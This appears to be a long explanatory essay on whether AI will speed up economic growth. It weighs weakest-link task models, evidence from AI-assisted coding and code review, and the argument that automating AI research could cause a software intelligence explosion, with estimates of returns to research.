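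Other economists, using different methods, get a similar range for the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points.

### Three endings with the same beginning

In both simulations, the distant future depends on what happens to the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities.

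In one scenario, people permanently keep some tasks, which might include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. In the simulation, they keep 3 per cent of tasks. Everything else eventually becomes so cheap that nearly all income goes to labour, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks, which is 0.5 per cent a year in the model.

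Once machines take over every task, all income goes to the owners of capital and growth explodes. If automation follows past patterns, this takes about two centuries, according to Balsinde's summary of the February talk.

In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, the human fraction shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays near 36 per cent, and growth accelerates because automation speeds up. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on Φ.

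These three futures are very different, but when AI continues past patterns, their growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. They share the same history up to 2023, when people still did 19 per cent of tasks, and differ only in what happens to the last 3 per cent or so of tasks. At the historical rate of decline of 1.7 per cent a year, the human share would take about 109 years to fall from 19 to 3 per cent. The feedback shortens this, but for most of a century the economy is automating tasks that are automatable in all three futures. Growth figures from those decades could not be used to tell which future was coming, which makes the transition hard to date.

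The 75-year figure depends on assumptions that Jones and Tonetti chose for illustration. If people permanently kept 10 per cent of tasks instead of 3, machines would reach that limit in under 40 years at the historical rate. In the faster simulation, the paths separate before 2060 even with 3 per cent. The similarity between the paths also requires automation to advance smoothly from easier tasks to harder ones. AI's uneven capabilities are a reason to doubt that, since a system that is superhuman at mathematics but unreliable at counting mugs may automate some kinds of work completely and hardly affect others.

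The slow growth in the first ending is also an assumption. Jones and Tonetti used introspection to choose 0.5 per cent a year as the rate of human improvement, matching the low values in their historical data. If AI helped people get 2 per cent better each year at caring for patients or wiring buildings, growth would settle at 2 per cent even though people never gave up those tasks.

### GATE and other ways to set the pace

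In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published a model with a similar structure, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), which Erdil and Besiroglu helped develop. It too has complementary tasks, gradual automation and research that feeds back into growth. The main difference is what determines the pace of automation. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can perform depends on the computing power used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The prospect of automation leads investors to pay for more chips, which can both train better systems and run them as additional workers.

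How long weak links hold back growth depends on how quickly the remaining tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on 70 years of tractors, telephone exchanges and computers, so people keep doing the last tasks for a long time. A GATE user has to assume how much computing power would be enough to automate everything. If a few more years of investment could provide that amount, the last weak links disappear quickly, and a low σ holds the economy back only briefly. If the amount is enormous, bottlenecks persist in GATE too. Jones and Tonetti list Epoch AI's work among the studies that highlight possible explosive growth from automating the production of goods and ideas.

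Neither approach has a good measurement of its most important number. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on past automation, whereas nobody has observed how much computing power it takes to automate kindergarten teaching. But that record is a good guide to AI only if AI automates tasks the way earlier machines did.

Data could also determine how fast work is automated. Jones and Tonetti mention a 2025 paper by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Sophia Xia, who extend Benjamin Jones and Liu's model so that data drives automation. If they are right, machines should take over work that leaves detailed records, such as programming, well before work that leaves few, such as comforting a patient at night. More chips alone would not remove the bottlenecks in work with few records, because somebody would first have to collect the data.

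### Would innovators aim at the bottlenecks?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, research adds to a single stock of ideas, which improves machines by the same proportion at every task they can do. Coey objects that real innovators work on what is most profitable. If nursing becomes the bottleneck for the whole economy, anyone who can automate part of it will get rich, so research should move towards nursing. Jones himself says that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce.

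The best reply is that innovators have always had this incentive. Labour in hospitals, schools and construction has been expensive for decades, and inventors have tried to replace it, but high prices don't make the work easier to automate. The historical automation rate already includes their successes and failures, so adding directed research on top of it would partly count the same effort twice.

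Still, the reply is weaker the further ahead one looks. If people permanently keep 3 per cent of tasks, the Baumol effect eventually shifts almost all spending to those tasks. The economy would then be many times richer than today's and could spend nearly its whole research budget on a handful of problems. Innovators have never had so large an incentive. It is hard to believe that people would keep improving at those tasks by only 0.5 per cent a year, unless customers specifically wanted a human being.

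Coey also argues that a model with a single stock of ideas can't represent AI that improves itself, because it doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from ideas about, say, fertiliser. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* addresses this with a network of research sectors, in which progress in one raises productivity in others. This technological feedback, combined with the extra spending that higher output makes possible, can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

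In a related objection, Coey thinks AI may change how quickly ideas get harder to find, by helping scientists find and recombine earlier work. Jones and Tonetti assume that new ideas per unit of research fall with the square of the existing stock, a constant exponent of −2. Under their formula, changing the exponent to −1.8 would raise Φ in the slower simulation from 0.95 to about 1.02, so growth would explode instead of settling down. Jones and Tonetti can answer that this would make little difference for a long time, since even a Φ of 2 takes 40 years to produce an explosion.

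### Does general-purpose AI break the historical rate?

Engineers had to invent a new machine for each task they automated, such as spinning, but a system that can learn many tasks might not need a separate invention for each. Bayesian Investor argues that AI gained this ability about a decade ago, when learning began to transfer from one task to another, and that Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show it. For this reason, and because he forecasts general-purpose robots by about 2030, he expects economic growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

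He also claims that Jones and Tonetti's model would roughly reproduce his forecast under his assumptions. A rough calculation supports him. For the share of tasks done by humans to fall from 19 per cent to 3 per cent in ten years, machines would have to take over about 18 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Dividing by 1 − σ, as in the historical calculation, gives growth of about 26 per cent a year, provided that machines improve fast enough to keep labour's share of income steady. So growth can be extremely fast despite weak links if automation removes them quickly enough. The two sides disagree about whether the automation rate will be near 2 per cent a year or near 20 per cent.

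The historical evidence supports the lower end. Even the computer industry, the fastest that Jones and Tonetti measured alongside software, had a rate of only about 4 per cent. The rate in software has risen considerably over time, as one would expect early on if Bayesian Investor were right, but it is still far below 18 per cent. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading gradually more than 20 years after driverless vehicles finished a desert race organised by DARPA, a US military research agency. He also recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

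Neither example is conclusive, because both mostly concern systems built for one purpose. Bayesian Investor relies on a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which shows rapid growth in the length of the tasks that general-purpose AI can complete, but these are mainly software tasks. He believes that the pattern extends to physical work and that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main thing holding robots back. If robots are late, the economy could automate most office work at 18 per cent a year and then slow down sharply when the remaining work was in places such as hospitals and building sites.

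Coey suggests adding "digital workers" to the model. Companies could multiply these workers much faster than a human population grows, which would ease the shortage that slows growth in Jones and Tonetti's model. But the model already lets firms accumulate machines and use them in place of people. Digital workers would remove a bottleneck only if they could do tasks that machines can't do now, so their effect again depends mainly on how general their abilities are.

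### What if the list of tasks changes?

Bayesian Investor singles out Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the economy needs the same tasks forever. Tilling the soil fits this assumption well, but nobody repaired computers or entered data into spreadsheets in 1900. The instructions to ChatGPT reinforce the assumption by excluding any task that did not exist in 1950.

Jones and Tonetti reply that they define tasks by purpose, so their model can represent a new procedure for an old purpose as a better machine. They also point out that new tasks need not help growth, because if every task is essential, each new one is another link that can fail. When they tried to build a richer model, in which people invent new kinds of goods that require new tasks, they got many of the same predictions.

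New tasks could change the result in either direction. If people do most of them, machines perform less than 81 per cent of today's work, and the human part of the economy has been shrinking more slowly than 1.7 per cent a year. Growth would then accelerate even more slowly than in the simulations. But AI might take on tasks that nobody could do before, or let firms reach the same result without a task that used to be essential. For example, a farm that grows crops in water doesn't need to till the soil, but an engineer looking for ways to automate tilling would not have found that solution. The economist Pascual Restrepo goes further, arguing that some human work isn't essential to growth.

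## Whether a bottleneck task can be avoided

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, who advises Anthropic, drops Jones and Tonetti's assumption that every task is essential and separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Output can rise indefinitely only if people or machines do ever more bottleneck work, or if the value of each unit of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed in amount and bounded in value per unit while output keeps rising.

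Restrepo lists energy production, food, shelter, logistics, science and decision-making among the likely bottlenecks. He suggests that work such as crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

### Growth with some work still human

Suppose machines can do the work behind 90 of an economy's 100 units of output, while hospitality, which stays human, provides the other 10. Machine output then grows tenfold. If hospitality is supplementary, the two parts can be added together, and total output reaches 910. Under Jones and Tonetti's rule, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, total output reaches only about 264, and further growth in machine output could not raise it above 268.

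Restrepo assumes that AI can in principle do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. From these assumptions he proves that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. If machines did everything except one bottleneck task, that task would become so valuable that firms would use as much computing power as it took to automate it. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so firms may leave it to people forever.

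After that, output grows as fast as computing power. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 per cent a year. Output growing at that rate would almost meet Erdil and Besiroglu's standard for explosive growth, even if people still worked as waiters and designers. If AI also does the science, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as computing power, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth doesn't accelerate without limit, because Restrepo's model takes the growth of computing power as given.

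This narrows the weakest-link view but doesn't refute it, since machines must still be able to do all the bottleneck work first. It weakens Jones and Tonetti's scenario in which people keep 3 per cent of tasks and growth falls to 0.5 per cent a year. Their rule doesn't allow for supplementary work. For any finite σ, even one above 1, the value of one more unit of a task whose quantity is fixed rises without limit as output grows, which makes every task a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition. Their scenario therefore assumes that the last 3 per cent of tasks are bottlenecks.

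Trends in pay could eventually show whether bottleneck tasks can be avoided. If the remaining human tasks are bottlenecks, nearly all income goes to the people who do them. In Restrepo's model, wages can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. But he also expects large temporary premiums for workers whose tasks AI can't yet do, so a few years of rising pay for nurses or electricians would fit both views.

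### Live performance and legal sign-off

Restrepo suggests that live performance may be supplementary. A steelworks or a laboratory doesn't need concerts, so a fixed number of concerts wouldn't stop either from expanding. Baumol's example of musicians provides a possible objection, because people may pay more and more for the same string quartet as they get richer. If there is no limit to what they would pay, concerts are a bottleneck by Restrepo's definition, and the Baumol effect would slow measured growth even while machine output multiplied.

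Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human being. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never tires, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human one. His argument is more convincing for therapy, where the patient wants to get better, than for a concert, where the audience may be paying to watch a person play. But most people already hear most of their music from recordings. Live music would hold back growth only if rich listeners refused to replace it with recordings or other pleasures, however cheap they were.

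Legal sign-off is harder to classify. Restrepo lists judicial work as supplementary but decision-making as a bottleneck, and a required signature can belong to either category. A shortage of judges for inheritance disputes hurts the families involved but doesn't stop factories. But if the law requires a licensed engineer to approve every new power station, the engineers' working hours limit how many stations a country can build, and every industry that needs electricity has to wait.

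The engineer's signature is a bottleneck because a rule requires it, so legislators could remove it, but AI that checks plans better than any engineer could not. Legislators might let one approval cover a hundred identical stations, and they would have more reason to do so as the losses from waiting grew. They might also refuse because they want a person to be accountable when something goes wrong. How long sign-off delays growth is therefore mostly a political question that can't be settled by testing AI's abilities. Restrepo accepts that the boundary between bottleneck tasks and other tasks depends on future preferences and the alternatives available, so it can't be determined from a list of today's tasks.

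### Concentrating on the remaining tasks

A firm can ease a bottleneck without automating it, by giving people more time for it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study this using Kremer's rule that the qualities of tasks multiply. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an explanation of their model, goes through the steps. A worker spreads h hours evenly over n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours it gets. When machines take over k tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the other n − k. Output changes

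from (a·h/n)^n to θ^k · (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k)

A lawyer might spend four hours a day reviewing documents and four on strategy. If a machine does the reviewing, the lawyer has eight hours for strategy, and its quality doubles. Even if the machine reviews documents only 60 per cent as well as the lawyer did, output rises by 20 per cent, because 0.6 × 2 is 1.2. Partial automation can thus raise the value of the lawyer's work, and with it the lawyer's pay. Whether firms employ more lawyers depends on demand for legal work. Gans warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that if clients don't want more of it, fewer lawyers may do the work that remains.

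The same model explains why adoption can come in jumps. Automating one task changes the return from automating the others, so a firm may prefer to adopt several tools together, even if each has improved smoothly. The incentive to automate is strongest when few tasks remain. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one task in a 20-task job, it must still pay someone to do the other 19. If only one task remains, the same investment saves the whole salary. Pay could therefore rise for years and then fall suddenly when the firm automates the last tasks.

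The size of the gain depends on the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time, without limit. A lawyer's eighth hour on a strategy is probably worth less than the first, and an engineer's signature doesn't improve with more time. Concentrating more time on a task helps most where careful attention improves the result, as in diagnosis or negotiation.

### Automating adjacent steps together

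Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that the order of tasks also matters. In their model, production is a sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, or prompt an AI system and check the result, trying again until it is right. The firm can also let AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have someone check only the final output. A chain needs fewer checks, but an attempt succeeds only if AI gets every step right. If prompting and checking take t minutes per attempt and AI succeeds at each step with probability q, a chain of k steps takes t/q^k minutes on average.

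Suppose four steps of a report take 8 minutes each by hand, while prompting and checking take 6 minutes. The table gives the shortest total time for the four steps. In the last column, work that AI can't do separates the steps, and the totals exclude the time for that work.

| AI's success rate per step | Four steps in a row | Four separated steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 minutes, all by hand | 32 minutes, all by hand |
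| 60% | 32 minutes, all by hand | 32 minutes, all by hand |
| 70% | 24.5 minutes, two chains of two | 32 minutes, all by hand |
| 80% | 14.6 minutes, one chain of four | 30 minutes, four separate checks |
| 90% | 9.1 minutes, one chain of four | 26.7 minutes, four separate checks |
| 100% | 6 minutes, one chain of four | 24 minutes, four separate checks |

When AI's success rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the firm still does every step by hand, so the total time stays the same. Just above 61 per cent, a chain of two AI steps becomes quicker than doing both by hand, and the firm switches to using AI for all four steps. The total time then falls quickly, though without a sudden drop at the switch, and by 80 per cent it is less than half of what it was. Someone who saw only the improvement from 50 to 60 per cent could wrongly conclude that better AI makes no difference.

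With human work between the steps, even perfect AI saves only a quarter of the time. An unautomated task therefore reduces the time saved more in the middle of a workflow than at the end.

A firm can also get round a weak link by giving that step to AI before AI is good at it. In an example from Demirer, Horton and colleagues, AI succeeds 95 per cent of the time at the first of three steps, 30 per cent at the second and 90 per cent at the third. Taken separately, the second step is faster for a person than for AI. Yet the plan that uses the least time is to let AI do all three steps, which takes 15.6 units of time. Giving each step to whoever does it better in isolation takes 35.4, mainly because the first step is slow both to do by hand and to check separately.

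This works only if failures do little harm and are easy to recognise. In the model, the worker can repeat a chain until it succeeds, which an analyst can do with a report but a surgeon can't do with an operation. The model also assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. A little extra checking time per step wouldn't change the logic, but people may find it much harder to spot a mistake that AI made five steps earlier.

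Demirer, Horton and colleagues compared their predictions with records of AI use, taking the order of steps partly from business processes documented by practitioners. AI use clustered in consecutive steps far more than it would by chance. AI was also more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it did the neighbouring steps. This supports the model but doesn't prove that chains are the cause, because neighbouring steps may be alike in other ways.

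### More code, fewer extra releases

Software offers the best test so far, because programmers adopted AI early and record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how output changed for each developer who adopted an AI tool and for a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year may have been using it privately.

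Developers who used every generation of tools made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but published only 30 per cent more releases (packaged versions meant for users). The table separates the effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, from those of agents that write code under the developer's supervision. A pull request is a proposed change that is ready for review.

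| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer, Musolff and Yang use the autocomplete results to estimate a σ of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. This is more direct evidence on weak links than estimates of how easily machinery replaces labour, although it covers only one industry. They call the estimate suggestive because they assume that σ is the same at every stage and that developers don't shift effort between stages.

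Their formula, applied stage by stage, implies that unlimited code with no help at later stages would raise releases by only about 9 per cent. Supervised agents have already raised releases by more than twice that, so the agents must be helping with later stages too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reach the same conclusion from the files, commits and pull requests, and expect that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI takes on more stages. The gap had not narrowed in their data. The percentage rise in releases was a little over a quarter of the rise in commits with autocomplete, and less than a fifth with supervised agents.

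Some of the measured gain may not come from AI. Developers often adopt tools when they are about to be busy, and those who adopted Docker, which does not use AI, made 23 per cent more commits. Agents also write wordy code, which inflates line counts. Neither problem explains why the gains shrink so much between commits and releases.

### How one company got round human review

Code review is one of the human stages between writing code and releasing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. It compares the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed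 the same.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. After removing changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute an increase by a factor of 1.46 to AI. The size of the effect is uncertain because two alternative methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent. He and colleagues think these figures understate an effect that grows with use.

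Because the workforce had also grown, the total number of pull requests more than tripled. The number of reviewers rose by only half, so each had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by changing who did the reviewing:

- The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.
- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.
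- Late in the study, the company began to let AI approve some changes automatically.

If the company had insisted on human review of every change, reviewers would have had to read far more or output would have stalled. Instead, within ten months, nearly a third of changes were going through without human review. This looks like a fairly short delay in reorganising. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but reversals are a poor measure of faults that take a year to appear, and He and colleagues claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly. If hidden faults are building up, the company has only postponed the work of understanding its code, which people may still have to do.

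The company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending, but the gains were still uneven. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones. Old code may remain a bottleneck for longer than review, because a manager can change an approval rule much faster than a team can rewrite ten years of software.

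Skipping code review is common, but using AI doesn't always lead to it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Both before and after coding agents spread, people other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears after weighting by contributor. Among the most heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators"), the review rate fell from about 50 to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that developers in open-source projects close most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without any explicit review.

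Faster review still doesn't guarantee that anyone uses the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in the Apple, Google or Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 per cent.

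The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or users don't find them. If the apps are poor, better AI and more time for testing could remove the bottleneck. If the limit is users' attention, the bottleneck will probably last much longer, because a software company can't give its customers more time by reorganising.

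## The argument that automating AI research is enough

The main argument for the critical-capability view starts from the fact that a company that builds AI can use its own product. Chan and colleagues point out that it can put each new system to work on the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. If machines could do AI research, AI could keep improving without waiting for customers or the rest of the economy.

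### From Good's machine to the automated coder

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop of machines designing better machines runs into a bottleneck.

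Good's argument assumes a machine that outdoes people at all intellectual work, so it doesn't single out a critical ability. Karnofsky identified one in a series of blog posts in 2021. He coined the name PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement", for AI that could do essentially all the human work involved in speeding up science and technology. He thought such a system could transform the world even if it was narrower than artificial general intelligence.

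Later authors narrowed the critical ability further, to AI research alone. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider systems that could replace any remote worker in AI research and development. Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* the following month. It includes an earlier milestone, a "superhuman coder" that takes over the engineering part of research. In later forecasts, the same group calls a similar milestone the "automated coder".

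The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues gave the argument its most prominent backing. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on their earlier work.

Put together, the argument has four premises:

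1. AI can take over AI research before it can take over most other work.
2. When it does, AI progress speeds up.
3. The acceleration continues even though improvements get harder to find.
4. The systems that result can master the tasks still left to people.

If the yardstick is the pace of AI progress, the first three premises are enough. Faster economic growth needs the fourth as well.

### Would AI research come first?

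Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is digital and has clear measures of success. They also point to competition, since the first company to automate the work would gain a large lead over its rivals. Few hospitals or building firms have a comparable reason to automate quickly.

Progress so far gives the premise some support. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in 2023 could do only AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, while today's best can do some that take hours or days. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can be less strict than the main conference. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

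One objection is that doing all of AI research takes nearly every cognitive skill. A researcher has to choose a question worth months of computing time, notice that a surprising result comes from a bug, and persuade colleagues to drop a failing project. Anyone improving a model's medical answers also has to know good medicine from bad. If fully automating AI research requires all these skills, it would happen at about the same time as the automation of other desk work. AI research would then be just one of the many tasks that have to be automated under the weakest-link view.

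But a skill can be easier to learn in one field than in another. An AI agent can change some training code, run it, and see whether the resulting model is better. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, feedback from the real world is often slower, noisier or more expensive. So AI could develop good judgement about training methods well before good judgement about drugs. This reply is convincing for small improvements that show results within hours, but weaker for choosing a research direction that might take a year to prove useful.

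The argument can also work without full automation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) builds a model in which people always keep some research tasks. Progress can still accelerate without more people or chips if the human share of tasks and the cost of running AI both fall fast enough. The speed of automation then matters more than whether machines ever do the last task, much as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations of economic growth.

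### Coding is only part of research

Automating coding would not automate all of AI research, though many people treat progress in coding as progress in research. A superhuman coder could write and test every program its employer asked for while people still decided what to ask for. *AI 2027* therefore has a later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", which automates all of AI research.

In a comment on the newsletter Interconnects, a reader who finds the scenario aggressive but plausible summarised the link between the two milestones. Once superhuman coders exist, people working without their help might need about five more years to build the superhuman researcher. If the coders tripled the pace of the work, for example, it would take 20 months. This version of the argument requires only that automated coding speed up the arrival of the superhuman researcher, not that it set off an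 explosion.

How much automated coding would speed up AI research depends on how far coding limits that research. If a team spends 40 per cent of its time on coding and can't speed up the rest of its work, instant coding would make the team about 1.7 times as fast, so five years of research would still take three.

Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, show how different the two measures can be. AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, but in August it did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

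Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may also help with some kinds of research much more than others. It should be especially useful for making existing programs run faster, because those improvements are easy to check, and less useful for designing new kinds of models. Some of the easy gains are limited. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Progress could then speed up for a while and slow down again, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

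### Millions of researchers on the same chips

The second premise, that automating AI research speeds it up, rests mainly on how many copies of a model a company could run. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can run a huge number of copies on the same chips.

Chan and colleagues estimate how much work those copies could do. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as one researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

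This assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computation to run than today's models. Forethought gives a less favourable example, in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. But the computation needed would probably soon fall. Chan and colleagues think that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

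A larger workforce only helps if research can use it. Chan and colleagues argue that it can, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers. That is plausible, but losing workers can hurt far more than gaining them helps. Under the rule for combining tasks used earlier for the furniture workshop, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, cutting one of two equally important inputs to a tenth reduces output by 87 per cent, while multiplying it by ten raises output by only 34 per cent. If researchers and the chips for their experiments are complements of this kind, adding millions of researchers would have a modest effect.

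Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months, and suggests that fully automating AI research might cut this to a month or two. Eth and Davidson describe the second figure as speculation.

### Returns to research

The third premise is that AI progress keeps accelerating even though improvements will become harder to find after the first ones. The argument needs this premise because a one-off increase in speed is not an explosion.

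Forethought explains the condition with an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down. At four papers, progress continues at the same pace, because twice as many researchers can do twice as much research in the same time.

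Returns to research (r) express this condition as a single number. They measure how many times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency therefore requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the previous one. If research labour grows in step with software efficiency, the workforce has meanwhile doubled, so each doubling takes

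2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At an r of 1.5, this comes to about 0.79, so progress accelerates. At 0.8 it is about 1.19, and progress slows. The table supposes that the first doubling takes 100 days.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 79 days | 40 days | 13 days | 437 days |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
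| 0.8 | 119 days | 200 days | 476 days | 2,461 days |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is 1.5, all later doublings combined would take only another 48 days, because each is so much shorter than the last. The total time converges on 485 days, when software would become infinitely efficient. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then.

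An r below 1 doesn't rule out a period of very fast progress either. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so AI software becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year even though progress keeps slowing.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from human work, before AI automates anything, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for computer vision, measuring effort by the number of people who had published in the field. Its estimates for less closely related software range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem.

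Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used a similar method for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), counting papers instead of people. They point out that this count misses ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models use residual connections, a technique that owes much to work on computer vision. Counting all the relevant research might show that total effort has grown more slowly, which would raise r.

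A second approach used OpenAI's staff and computing power between 2022 and 2025. Staff numbers grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on computing about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency about threefold. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96. This method has a similar gap to counting papers, since it leaves out outside researchers, whose work often inspires OpenAI's own.

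Cunningham and colleagues use rounder numbers, assuming that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1. But published estimates of software progress vary widely. One estimate they cite is tenfold growth in efficiency a year, which would make r about 2.1. Another, for the main stage of training at the largest scale, is 2.5-fold growth, which would make r about 0.8.

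Tadepalli separates improvements that make AI cheaper to run on tasks it can already do from improvements that let it do new tasks. His estimate for the first kind is the closest to r.

| Software | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision (Epoch AI) | Researchers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Two other fields of AI | Papers | 1.2 or more | 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7 |
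| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | None given |
| Leading AI models | Staff and computing at AI companies | 1 | None given |
| Efficiency on existing tasks | Research inputs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |

The ranges cover 90 per cent of the probability, except for Tadepalli's, which covers 95 per cent. Only the language-model estimate based on papers has a range entirely above 1. The estimates that count computing power as an input are so close to 1 that a small error would change the conclusion. Tadepalli ran simulations that allowed for uncertainty in all his inputs, and a software intelligence explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. The share was zero among the 20 per cent of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent among the 20 per cent with the fastest.

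The ranges also leave out some important uncertainties. All the data come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some inventions bring large gains only when developers train with a lot of computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains when they train with little. Chan and colleagues accept that r would therefore be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. Forethought reduces its best guess to between 0.5 and 2 for this reason, and a simple correction by Ho and Whitfill would put all their estimates below 1.

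Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Most estimates ignore what developers gain after the main stage of training, such as by fine-tuning a model or giving it better tools. They also treat improvements in AI as if they only added more researchers of the same ability. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If one brilliant researcher can discover more than any number of mediocre ones, smarter AI could speed up research more than the standard calculation predicts. The same objection counts against the estimate of 20 million AI researchers, since that many copies of a mediocre system might discover very little.

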